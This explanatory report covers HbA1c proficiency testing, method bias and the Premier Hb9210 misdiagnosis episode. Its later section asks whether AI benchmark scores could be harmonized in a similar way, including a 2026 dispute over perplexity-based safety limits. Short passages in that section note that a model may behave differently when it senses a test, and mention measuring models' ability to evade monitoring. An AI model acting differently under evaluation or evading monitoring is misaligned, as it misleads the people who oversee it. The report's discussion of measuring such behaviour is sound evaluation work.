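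CMS's limits are unlikely to have a large effect on typical laboratories, because CMS used data from earlier tests to aim for limits that only 1% to 2% of results would miss. If misses were spread randomly among laboratories, between one and four laboratories in 1,000 would fail a given round. But they are probably concentrated in weaker laboratories, so the test puts pressure on those laboratories and very little on the rest.

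Some evidence suggests that testing helped. In one CAP survey, laboratories that had taken part for longer had significantly fewer unacceptable results. CAP's study of repeated failures showed that these had led some laboratories to find and correct technical problems. Many small laboratories had no outside check before CLIA, so they had more to gain than the large laboratories that had volunteered for surveys since the 1940s.

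But results can also improve because the worst laboratories leave. Suppose 90 laboratories have a standard deviation of 5% around the target and another ten have a standard deviation of 15%. The group's standard deviation is 6.7%. If the ten stop offering the test, the figure falls to 5%, although no laboratory has improved. Patients still benefit if a better laboratory measures their samples instead. Patients may not benefit if a doctor's office that keeps failing switches to a waived device and leaves proficiency testing.

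Testing has not eliminated poor performance either. According to MLO's *CLIA requirements for proficiency testing*, a trade magazine article, unsuccessful performance and failure to enrol were the second and third most common serious deficiencies that CMS cited in 2012. As late as 2006, CDC assembled a 13-member working group to assess whether proficiency testing was effective, according to a report for CDC (2007).

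Special handling of proficiency testing samples makes the results harder to interpret. CMS found that some laboratories had sent samples elsewhere and then changed the answers they had already submitted online. It proposed that programmes track such changes, but dropped the idea after the programmes objected to the cost and effort. The statute provides for on-site proficiency testing, which would make it harder for laboratories to get outside help, but the 2022 rule removed that option from several parts of the regulations.

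Studies have found a significant correlation between laboratories' proficiency testing results for cholesterol and their routine work, so the tests give some indication of how well laboratories measure patients' samples. The correlation does not rule out the possibility that every laboratory does better when it knows it is being tested. But extra care does not correct an error in a purchased calibrator, so an accuracy-based survey with commutable samples can still reliably show how well a manufacturer's method is calibrated.

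## Where HbA1c results still disagree in 2026

The best evidence of how closely American laboratories now agree on HbA1c comes from CAP's main survey, which uses fresh blood and takes its targets from reference laboratories. *College of American Pathologists (CAP) GH5 Survey Data* (Rohlfing, 2026) reports the second round of 2026, in which about 2,500 laboratories took part. That round was the newest on NGSP's website at the end of November.

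| Target | Average of all laboratories | CV | Results within 6% of target | Lowest method average | Highest method average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.79% | 5.79% | 2.7% | 98.5% | 5.60% (Bio-Rad D-100) | 5.94% (Tosoh G8) |
| 6.34% | 6.33% | 2.6% | 98.8% | 6.17% (Vitros) | 6.55% (Tosoh G8) |
| 6.91% | 6.90% | 2.5% | 98.8% | 6.70% (Abbott Afinion 2) | 7.17% (Tosoh G8) |
| 8.01% | 8.00% | 2.7% | 97.4% | 7.56% (Siemens Dimension Vista) | 8.35% (Tosoh G8) |
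| 9.71% | 9.71% | 2.7% | 96.8% | 9.39% (Siemens Dimension Vista) | 10.18% (Tosoh G8) |

The average across all the laboratories was almost exactly right on every sample, but some methods had large biases. The largest was 0.47 percentage points, for the Tosoh G8 on the sample with the highest HbA1c.

The sample with a target of 6.34% is just below the diagnostic threshold of 6.5%. If results are normally distributed, about two thirds of the 205 laboratories with a Tosoh G8 would report 6.5% or more before rounding, but only about 1% of the 190 laboratories with a Vitros system would. A patient's repeat test at the same laboratory would usually fall on the same side of the threshold. CAP accepts results within 6% of the target, which is 5.96% to 6.72% for this sample, so more than nine in ten laboratories in each group would pass.

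Manufacturers could correct much of the remaining disagreement. In the two rounds of 2026, the G8 averaged too high on all ten samples and the Vitros too low on all ten. Such consistent bias is a calibration problem. For the 6.34% sample, Rohlfing's figures for each method imply that differences between method averages account for more than a third of the total variance. If every method averaged exactly the target value, the overall CV would fall from 2.6% to about 2.1%. Correcting only the G8 and the Vitros would bring it to about 2.3%, which is below the 2.5% that NGSP would like to see.

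The rest of the variation is between laboratories that use the same method. Fifteen methods had a between-laboratory CV of 2.5% or less on all five samples, and 69% of laboratories used one of them. The lowest pass rate for any method was 81.3%.

### Sixteen years of surveys

Rohlfing also lists the overall CV for nearly every sample since 2010. The table gives the average for selected years.

| Year | Average CV of all samples |
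|---|---|
| 2010 | 3.9% |
| 2014 | 3.6% |
| 2016 | 3.0% |
| 2019 | 3.1% |
| 2022 | 2.5% |
| 2024 | 2.8% |
| 2026 (two rounds) | 2.7% |

Agreement improved by about a third between 2010 and 2022 and has hardly changed since. Both periods of clear improvement followed stricter limits. CAP and the NGSP each began to require results within 6% in 2014, and the NGSP moved to 5% in 2019. Neither has tightened its limit since. Stricter limits may have pushed manufacturers to improve, though laboratories were also replacing instruments throughout.

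Critics feared that accuracy would decline under the looser federal limit, in force since January 2025. Accuracy has not declined so far in this survey, but this is weak reassurance because CAP-accredited laboratories must still meet a 6% limit.

### The European trial

Each year since 2016, organisers of national surveys in the EurA1c project have sent the same two samples to laboratories in many countries. *Report EurA1c 2023 HbA1c Trial* (Siebelder, 2024) describes a round with 4,082 sets of results from 22 countries. For fresh blood, the average bias was −0.1 mmol/mol and the between-laboratory CV was 3.9%.

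That CV is much higher than the American one because it is in IFCC units. Converted to NGSP units, it is about 2.7%, the same as CAP's average for 2023. Before calculating it, the organisers removed the 0.5% of results that were more than 25% from the target. Technical problems forced them to set that year's targets with secondary methods instead of the IFCC reference procedure.

Agreement has improved modestly since the first round, when the CV for fresh blood was 4.4%. *EurA1c* estimated that about one laboratory in 20 then exceeded the IFCC's limit of 5 mmol/mol for total error. It concluded that most of the error came from variation between laboratories and little from bias. For whole countries, this is partly because methods that read too high offset those that read too low in the national average, so their differences count as variation between laboratories rather than bias.

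In the first round, eleven Austrian laboratories that used Abbott's enzymatic assay agreed closely with one another (CV 2.6%), but their results averaged 5.8 mmol/mol too low, or about half a percentage point in NGSP units. They had received freeze-dried samples, so the organisers suspected a matrix effect. A reference laboratory then measured fresh and freeze-dried samples with the same assay and found no difference, which suggests that the error came from calibration in Austria.

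An instrument's performance in one place can be a poor guide to its performance in another. In 2023, Bio-Rad Variant instruments had a CV of 2.6% among 16 laboratories in one German survey and 8.1% among six in Hungary. The EurA1c Trial Group suggests that such differences can come from a laboratory's maintenance and staff training, or from how the manufacturer trains customers and manages new batches.

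The 2023 results for freeze-dried samples had a coefficient of variation of 6.1%, but part of that variation came from the samples themselves. The Siemens DCA devices averaged 7.7 mmol/mol too high on freeze-dried blood and only 0.3 mmol/mol too high on fresh blood.

### Haemoglobin variants

An assay that is accurate for nearly everyone can still give a few patients the wrong result. One cause is an inherited haemoglobin variant. Haemoglobins S, C, D and E each differ from normal haemoglobin by one amino acid in the beta chain. People with one normal gene and one variant gene have a condition called a trait, and they make both kinds of haemoglobin. They are usually healthy and may not know they carry the variant.

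Haemoglobin variants affect ion-exchange methods most, because a different amino acid can change the molecule's charge and so change when it leaves the column. Suppose that 600 of every 1,000 haemoglobin molecules in a patient's blood are normal and 400 are a variant, and that 5% of each kind carry glucose at the end of the beta chain. That makes 30 glycated normal molecules and 20 glycated variant ones. The reported HbA1c depends on when the variant molecules leave the column.

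| What the instrument counts | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Normal haemoglobin only | 30 ÷ 600 | 50 mmol/mol (6.7%) |
| All the variant in the total, but none of it as HbA1c | 30 ÷ 1,000 | 30 mmol/mol (4.9%) |
| Glycated variant as HbA1c, with the rest of the variant left out | 50 ÷ 620 | 81 mmol/mol (9.5%) |

The numbers are invented and the errors are extreme, but both kinds occur. English and Lenters-Westra warn that some rare variants fall under the peak for ordinary haemoglobin, so the printout looks normal but the result is too low.

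Manufacturers have largely solved the problem of interference from the four common haemoglobin variant traits (HbS, HbC, HbD and HbE). NGSP's *HbA1c Assay Interferences* (2024) summarises the evidence for the most widely used methods.

| Type of method | S, C, D and E traits | Fetal haemoglobin |
|---|---|---|
| Ion exchange | No significant effect on most; some versions of the Arkray HA-8180V give no result for D or E | No significant effect below 25% to 30% |
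| Capillary electrophoresis | No significant effect | No significant effect below about 15% |
| Boronate affinity | No significant effect | No significant effect below about 11% |
| Immunoassay | No significant effect on most; studies disagree on whether the DCA Vantage reads too high for S and E | No significant effect below about 10% on two systems; NGSP assumes an effect where nobody has tested |
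| Enzymatic | No significant effect | NGSP assumes an effect where nobody has tested |

An effect too small for NGSP to count as significant can still change a diagnosis. NGSP counts an effect as significant only if it exceeds 6% of the result, which is 0.36 percentage points when HbA1c is 6%. A patient with a true value of 6.3% could therefore get 6.6%, which is above the 6.5% threshold for diabetes, from a method listed with "no significant effect."

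Sources also disagree about whether haemoglobins S and C affect immunoassays. According to a 2025 article in CLN, these variants can stop the antibody from binding and make the result too low. This could happen with an antibody that recognises the sixth amino acid in the chain, which is the one these variants alter. But most of the antibodies used recognise no more than the first five, which explains why NGSP found so little effect.

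Fetal haemoglobin is harder to deal with. It normally disappears almost entirely after infancy, but some people continue to make it. It has no beta chains, so an immunoassay counts it in the total haemoglobin but detects no HbA1c on it. In a simple model, a patient with 15% fetal haemoglobin and a true HbA1c of 64 mmol/mol (8.0%) would get a result of 54 mmol/mol (7.1%). Boronate affinity methods also give results that are too low when fetal haemoglobin is high, because less glucose attaches to it. The Vitros system is unusually sensitive and shows a significant effect above 5% fetal haemoglobin.

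Recalibration cannot fix such an error. If the manufacturer raised the calibration until the patient with fetal haemoglobin got 8.0%, a patient with the same true value and no fetal haemoglobin would get 9.0%. The laboratory has to measure the blood of the patient with fetal haemoglobin by a different method, so someone has to notice the problem first. An ion-exchange printout may show an unexpected peak, but an immunoassay gives only a number. CAP's survey is little help here because it uses pooled blood.

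### Point-of-care devices

Many people who run point-of-care devices have no laboratory training, and they can do little to correct a bias. A laboratory can recalibrate a large analyser that has drifted, but English and Lenters-Westra explain that the manufacturer fixes the calibration of most point-of-care devices at the factory.

Each new batch of test cartridges can therefore have a different bias. If one batch reads 3% higher than the last, a patient whose result would have been 6.3% gets 6.5%. At a meeting with manufacturers, someone asked whether there were criteria for variation between batches (NGSP, 2025). Carla Siebelder, who coordinates the IFCC's HbA1c network, answered that this was the manufacturers' responsibility.

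Few of these problems show up in surveys, because most waived tests are exempt from proficiency testing. CAP's HbA1c survey for waived devices has only about 400 participants and sends them three samples twice a year.

The most thorough recent evaluation found large differences between devices. The diagnostics organisation FIND and the European Reference Laboratory tested 19 devices, most of which they had bought independently, and published the results in 2025. According to the NGSP minutes, five met both the IFCC and the NGSP criteria when compared with at least one reference laboratory. Another five met only the IFCC criteria, so nine met neither. Some devices had a CV as high as 15%. If that figure is in NGSP units, about a third of repeated results for a patient with a true value of 7.0% would be below 6.0% or above 8.0%.

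WHO no longer plans an independent performance evaluation of HbA1c devices as part of its prequalification programme, which checks tests that poorer countries may buy. It now reviews the manufacturer's documents and labelling and inspects the factory. The 2025 results are a good reason to keep the independent evaluation.

The better devices can perform about as well as laboratory analysers. The IFCC's limit for the bias plus two standard deviations is 5 mmol/mol. At 50 mmol/mol, two standard deviations have the same numerical value as the CV in percent, so a group of users meets the limit if its bias in mmol/mol and its CV in percent total no more than 5. The table applies this rule to the fresh-blood results that Siebelder reports for 2023.

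| System | Sets of results | Bias (mmol/mol) | CV | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbott Afinion (point of care) | 130 | −1.6 | 3.0% | 4.6 |
| Roche cobas b 101 (point of care) | 22 | −1.0 | 3.7% | 4.7 |
| Siemens DCA (point of care) | 161 | +0.3 | 4.8% | 5.1 |
| HemoCue HbA1c 501 (point of care) | 13 | +0.3 | 5.8% | 6.1 |
| Tosoh G11 (laboratory) | 253 | +0.8 | 1.9% | 2.7 |
| Abbott Architect (laboratory) | 45 | −2.4 | 3.0% | 5.4 |

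The Afinion and the cobas b 101 met the limit, while the Architect, a large laboratory analyser, missed it because of its bias. In CAP's latest survey, the Afinion 2 had a CV of 2.0% to 2.3% across 75 laboratories, but read 0.14 to 0.25 percentage points too low. These figures probably overstate the devices' performance, because clinics that join a survey are likely to take more care than others.

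### Why a certificate does not guarantee good results

Almost every method passes certification. In 2024, 241 of 243 methods met the IFCC's basic criterion, according to the NGSP minutes. In the first EurA1c round, however, only 13 of 24 manufacturers' groups clearly met the same criterion with fresh blood. The dates and methods differ, but those differences alone can't explain so wide a gap.

Rohlfing gives several reasons for the disagreement. A manufacturer earns an NGSP certificate at its own site, with one instrument and one batch of reagents and calibrator, under the best conditions. Its customers use many instruments and several batches, and some prepare the samples differently. If the manufacturer has just changed the method to pass, some customers may still be using the old version. According to the organisers of Thailand's national HbA1c survey, laboratories also store reagents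 at the wrong temperature, replace parts, or start a new batch without recalibrating.

A recent failure in England involved the Premier Hb9210, a Trinity Biotech analyser that uses boronate affinity, which is a good method for patients with haemoglobin variants. In October 2023, 12 British laboratories with this analyser averaged only 0.6 mmol/mol too high in EurA1c. Over the next year and a half, some English laboratories began to get results that were too high. MHRA's *Trinity Biotech Premier Hb9210™ HbA1c Analyser* (2025), a safety notice issued in July 2025 by Britain's medicines and devices regulator, reported that patients had been wrongly diagnosed with diabetes and prediabetes. The notice describes the analyser as intended for monitoring people who already have diabetes, but hospitals had also used it for diagnosis.

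The BBC's *Error leaves 55,000 diabetes patients needing new tests* found that 16 hospital trusts used the machines. Westgard QC's *PFLM Response to HbA1c bias review* (2026), written by a group of British laboratory specialists, gives the results from Luton and Dunstable Hospital, which invited more than 11,000 patients for another test. About three quarters came. The diagnosis changed from diabetes to prediabetes for 21% of patients, and from prediabetes to normal for another 21%.

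The bias did not cause all of these changes. People retested because their first result was high tend to get a lower second result, and some had probably changed their diet or started treatment. Freeman (2026), in *Mass Diabetes Diagnoses in the UK*, estimates that the fault led to 50,000 to 55,000 misdiagnoses. That seems too high, because about that many people needed another test, and fewer than half of the patients in Luton changed category.

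Doctors and laboratory staff reported the problem. Routine quality control should have revealed it earlier, but some laboratories had compared their results with the average of other Premier users instead of the IFCC target, which hid the shared bias.

Trinity Biotech (2026) announced in February that the Premier was the only system to win the IFCC's gold classification for that year. Gold allows a total error of at most 1.1 mmol/mol. In CAP's survey six months later, results from 46 American laboratories using the Premier averaged 0.15 percentage points too low on the 6.91% sample. This average bias of about 1.6 mmol/mol was alone larger than the total error that gold allows.

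The British specialists think laboratories would have caught the fault months earlier if they had tracked the average of their own patients' results. Very few did, although the method costs almost nothing. If patients' results have a standard deviation of 15 mmol/mol, the average of 900 results has a standard error of 0.5, so a shift of 2 mmol/mol stands out. The average also moves when the mix of patients changes, so the laboratory still needs a sample with a reference value to find the cause.

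## Whether AI evaluators' scores could be harmonized the same way

Companies, research institutes and government bodies test AI models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The same model can get quite different scores from different evaluators, even though they can all use the same questions. That should make agreement easier than in clinical laboratories, where the blood for a survey runs out.

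### One model, several scores

In 2025 the research institute Epoch AI tested OpenAI's o3 model on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. The model scored about 10%, well below OpenAI's highest claimed score. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*, OpenAI had probably tested a version with more computing power than the one it released. It may also have used better supporting software or a different subset of the problems.

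The disagreement is smaller on simple benchmarks. GPQA-Diamond consists of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compares four popular programs for running it, which all word the instructions differently. When Epoch varied the wording and the randomness of the answers for one model, the scores ranged from 74% to 80%. Chance could explain the whole range, because a score of 77% on 198 questions has a standard error of about three percentage points.

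Epoch AI also found no significant difference between its GPQA scores for leading models and the developers' own. This is good evidence against large differences, but the comparison could have missed a gap of four or five points.

Larger gaps appear when a model works as an agent, taking many steps and using tools to finish a task. The software that supplies the tools and instructions is called a scaffold. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, Epoch reports that switching scaffolds changed the score by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

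The computing resources available during a test can also affect an AI's score. Anthropic ran the Terminal-Bench 2.0 benchmark with the same Claude model and scaffold under six different resource settings. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% under the strictest limit to 0.5% with no limit. gu-log's *Anthropic Exposes AI Benchmarks' Dirty Secret* (2026) says such differences can change a score by up to 6 points. It also repeats Anthropic's advice to distrust leads of less than 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their settings.

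Some of the disagreement is imprecision rather than bias. LayerLens' *What a benchmark score actually measures* reports that the company, which sells evaluation services, ran Qwen3.7 Max twice on SWE-bench Verified in June 2026 with the same scaffold and got 70.6% and 72.8%, a difference of 11 problems out of 500. Averaging repeated runs reduces this scatter, and Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA-Diamond. But averaging doesn't remove the bias from an unsuitable scaffold, just as repeating a measurement doesn't remove a laboratory's bias.

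### A joint test by three governments

In October and November 2024, government institutes in the United States, Britain and Singapore ran the closest equivalent to an early laboratory survey. They tested the same open model, Llama-3.1 405B, and published the results in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. The tests included GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and SQuAD2.0, a reading comprehension test that includes questions the text does not answer.

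| Institute | GSM8K | SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, corrected to 96.2% | 77.5% |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% | 73.3% |
| United States | 96.4% | 82.7% |

The institutes shared their code and the model's answers, and traced the difference in GSM8K scores to how the software picked out the final answer and how long an answer it allowed. Correcting both raised Singapore's score by 6.3 points, so about six in ten of the mistakes it had recorded came from the software rather than the model.

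None of the three teams had made a mistake on SQuAD2.0. The American team had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent time improving the instructions, while the other two had used basic instructions. The teams had therefore measured different things, as had the laboratories that reported HbA1 and HbA1c under similar names.

In the exercise, the institutes also had an advantage over clinical laboratories, because they could read each other's code and find the cause of an error within weeks. A laboratory could not identify the cause from a survey result alone.

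The network has since run two more exercises. The second tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The third, described in UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, tested agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats.

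### When one score can be converted into another

Suppose two evaluators test the same three models. The table gives two invented versions of Evaluator B's scores.

| | Evaluator A | Evaluator B, first case | Evaluator B, second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 60% | 54% | 59% |
| Model 2 | 70% | 64% | 57% |
| Model 3 | 80% | 74% | 76% |

In the first case, Evaluator B is always 6 points lower, so adding 6 to its scores reproduces Evaluator A's. If the gap changed steadily with the score, an equation with a slope could convert one evaluator's scores to the other's, as the master equation does for HbA1c.

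In the second case, Evaluator B's scores are again 6 points lower on average, but adding 6 points to each gives 65%, 63% and 82%. Model 2's score is still 7 points too low, which ranks it below Model 1. No equation that always converts a higher score to a higher result can restore the correct order. Evaluator B may limit the length of answers and cut off Model 2's reasoning. If so, it has to change the limit, just as a manufacturer has to redesign an assay that responds to the wrong substance.

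Even a constant gap between two evaluators' scores is less useful than one between laboratory methods, because a new AI model may behave unlike any earlier one, whereas new patients' blood mostly behaves like the samples used to derive the HbA1c conversion. Percentages also stop at 100, so adding a constant 6 points would convert a score of 97% from Evaluator B to an impossible 103%.

Real disagreements often seem to resemble the second case. Changing the scaffold affected Kimi K2 Thinking more than GPT-5. Epoch also found that companies hosting open models ran the newer GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. A proper test would need two evaluators to score dozens of models in common, as a manufacturer and a reference laboratory measure the same 40 blood samples. Until someone does this, matching the test conditions is safer than converting the scores.

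### What a score should measure

Matching conditions requires defining what the test measures, the equivalent of a measurand in laboratory testing. Guidance on this is recent. In 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which also certifies pure cholesterol, sought comments on draft advice for benchmark testing. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says consistent practices are "only beginning to emerge".

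In July 2026, the international network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The network advises evaluators to define the ability they want to measure before they start, and to record the model version, the company hosting it, the instructions, the amount of reasoning allowed and the scoring method.

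These details can change what a score means. A model with a 50% chance of solving each problem on a single attempt will score about 50% if it gets one attempt per problem, but about 97% if it gets five independent attempts and needs only one success.

Evaluators also disagree about whether every model should get the same instructions and tools. Identical conditions simplify comparisons but may suit one model better than another. The network's guidance therefore calls for scoring every model the same way but allows different instructions when the aim is to measure the most a model can do. Epoch AI likewise recommends a standard scaffold for comparing models and the best available products for finding their limits.

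*Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that outside auditors report two scores, one obtained with the developer's preferred tools and one under standard conditions. This is sensible as long as the two scores have different names. Only the test under standard conditions could serve as a reference procedure, because the other score depends on how much skill and effort went into helping the model.

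Some parts of a reference procedure exist. Evaluators can use shared software such as Inspect and Moonshot, and Epoch AI publishes the code for its tests. But they have no independent true value to compare scores with. Chemists can weigh pure cholesterol, but nobody can build a model known in advance to have 70% of some ability. Evaluators would have to agree on a scale for a standard test, so the result would be harmonization rather than standardization in the strict sense.

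Even a standardized test can have errors in its answer key. According to Understanding AI, about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, contain errors, so a model cannot legitimately score much above 93%. Evaluators who used the same faulty key would agree on a model's score, but they would all mark some correct answers wrong.

### Test material and its weaknesses

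Evaluators could check part of their work with something much like a survey sample. An organiser could send them a file of stored answers that experts had already marked, and each evaluator would score it with its own software. This would have exposed an error in picking out final answers, but not a limit on answer length, which takes effect while the model is writing.

To check the whole process, the organiser could choose an open model, as the three institutes did with Llama. Everyone can download an identical copy, which doesn't degrade over time. But many evaluators use a copy hosted by another company, and hosting can change the results. Epoch found hosts that cut off long answers, and one that did not receive the setting for how much reasoning the model should do.

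An open model may also be a poor substitute for the models that evaluators care about most. If the same scaffold change lowered Kimi K2 Thinking's score by 15% and GPT-5's by 11%, a correction based on Kimi would be too large for GPT-5. A non-commutable survey material causes the same kind of error in laboratory testing.

Leaked questions create a similar problem. Suppose a benchmark has 200 questions and a model's training data contained the answers to 40 of them. If the model answers those 40 correctly and gets 60% of the rest right, it will score 68%, although it would get only 60% on new questions. Every evaluator who uses the benchmark will report the same inflated score, just as laboratories that use the same biased cholesterol method will agree on inaccurate results.

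The obvious remedy is to keep the questions secret. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a new NIST programme that tests models on data they have not seen, starting with models that handle both images and text. Questions are harder to keep secret from agents that can search the web. Epoch notes that agents may find the original questions online, so evaluators have to keep updating a list of blocked sites.

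A model may also behave differently when something in the scenario suggests that it is being tested. The network's guidance warns that this can happen even if the model never mentions being tested. A few artificial details in an otherwise realistic scenario could therefore make a model look safer than it is in ordinary use.

Unlike cholesterol, an AI model may respond to being measured. The distortion from a processed sample also usually stays steady enough for a manufacturer to correct for it. An evaluator could compare a model's behaviour in tests with records of ordinary use, but the difference might change with the next version of the model.

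Benchmarks also become outdated much faster than clinical tests. According to Understanding AI, GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU in 2020 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, after which companies largely stopped reporting the test. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. The diabetes trial alone took ten years, and a programme that spent that long perfecting one benchmark would finish long after the benchmark had stopped distinguishing between models. A harmonization programme would instead need a standard way to introduce new tests and compare them with the old ones.

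Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale. Like the consensus targets for thyroid tests, it uses several imperfect measurements to estimate something that nobody can measure directly. But Epoch AI found an average rank correlation of only 0.73 between 15 benchmarks, whereas each thyroid assay correlated with the consensus at 0.995 or higher. The two statistics are not strictly comparable, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the benchmarks measure partly different abilities. The index is therefore more like a summary of several abilities than a measurement of a single quantity.

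### From a score to its consequences

The diabetes trial gave doctors a reason to care whether a patient's HbA1c was 7% or 9%. Much less evidence links benchmark scores to real-world outcomes. If a model's score on a cybersecurity test rises from 60% to 70%, the model has probably become more capable, but the increase does not show how much more damage someone could do with it.

NIST has begun to study how models perform outside benchmarks. GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* describes a pilot that combines experts' judgements with feedback from human testers in varied real-world conditions. The pilot could show which scores predict useful or harmful results, though a link found for one generation of models might not hold for the next.

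Average scores can also hide differences that matter to users. One agent might always complete the same 80 out of 100 tasks, while another completes each task four times out of five. Both average 80%, but users can learn which tasks to give the first agent, whereas they can't predict when the second will fail. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) urged NIST to consider its researchers' findings on the reliability of agents.

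### Certificates and who would demand them

Certifying evaluation software could have the same advantage as certifying manufacturers' methods, because correcting an error in a popular program would correct it for everyone who installed the update. To be certified, the software might have to mark a set of stored answers correctly and reproduce known results for several open models.

There is little sign of such a programme. The Box Commons, a little-known organisation, asks NIST in its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) to address evaluations used for certification, but NIST's draft deals with voluntary practices. A certificate for the software would not cover the scaffold, the hosting company or the evaluator's settings, which cause much of the disagreement, so AI evaluators would need regular surveys too, as HbA1c laboratories do.

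The law so far requires little agreement between evaluators' scores. According to the network's guidance, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible. But even if one evaluator documents a test well enough for others to repeat it, a second evaluator can use different settings and get a different score.

Commercial pressure helped to spread HbA1c certificates, but it may work against agreement among AI evaluators. An AI developer gains from publishing the highest score it can defend, and a standard test may produce a lower one. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* therefore proposes that auditors commit in advance to publishing their results when a model is released. It suggests that the auditors be non-profits with several funders, including developers, but with no developers on their boards. Large customers and governments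 could support this by relying only on these auditors' scores.

### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026 Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity as a reference measure that needs no scaffold, instructions or answer key. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that developers should use it to compare models and to help set shared safety standards.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of its training. The model gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of one. If it typically gives the correct token a probability of one half, its perplexity is 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. Researchers often report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss. Lower values are better for both measures.

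The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when models began to solve open mathematics problems. If the loss uses natural logarithms, these figures correspond to perplexities of 2.7 and 2.1. Under the chief scientist's proposal, developers would agree on limits and not cross the first limit until they could monitor AI behaviour well enough.

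Loss has an exact definition, which most benchmarks lack, but the companies' figures are not comparable because each company measures loss on its own private code. Faisal (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that only the shapes of the two companies' curves can be compared, not their heights.

Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that companies also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 240. If one divides it into 300 tokens and the other into 250, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.96. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this difference, much as an equation converts one HbA1c unit to another. Losses measured on two companies' code would still not be comparable, because some code is easier to predict.

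Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, raised a more serious objection in December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) explains that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. The table combines Kaplan's figures as reported by The Rupture Brief, Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), and 凤凰网's Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal index.

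| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | Roughly the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

No equation can convert loss to capability for these models, because models with the same loss have scores from 127 to 149. A limit on loss could also have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

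The relationship between perplexity and capability also changes over time. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates that among open reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability rises about half as fast as it does among the best open models. If this applied to the leading companies, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the rate of progress. Ivanov doubts that the estimate would transfer so directly, especially if a limit pushed companies to improve models in other ways.

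According to 凤凰网, Kaplan also thinks companies could easily make their loss look worse without weakening their models. A company near a limit would have a strong reason to do this, whereas a laboratory gains nothing by deliberately reporting the wrong cholesterol value. Kaplan adds that a limit on pretraining alone would encourage more reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk of models acting against people's intentions.

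These objections count against using loss as the only limit, but not against publishing it. Mowshowitz considers it useful for following one company's progress, even if companies cannot yet be compared. Pachocki's proposal allows for other measurements. Kaplan wants to track loss alongside a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Those three are closer to what a safety limit is meant to control, but much harder to measure consistently.

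OpenAI's leaders supported shared limits in *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the leaders did not say what the first limit would be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The Rupture Brief says Kaplan's reply raises the possibility of independent testers and evaluators working inside the companies. Such evaluators could run the same secret text through every company's model and report the loss per character. That would make the figures comparable, but the evaluators would still have to test the finished models to find out what the models can do.
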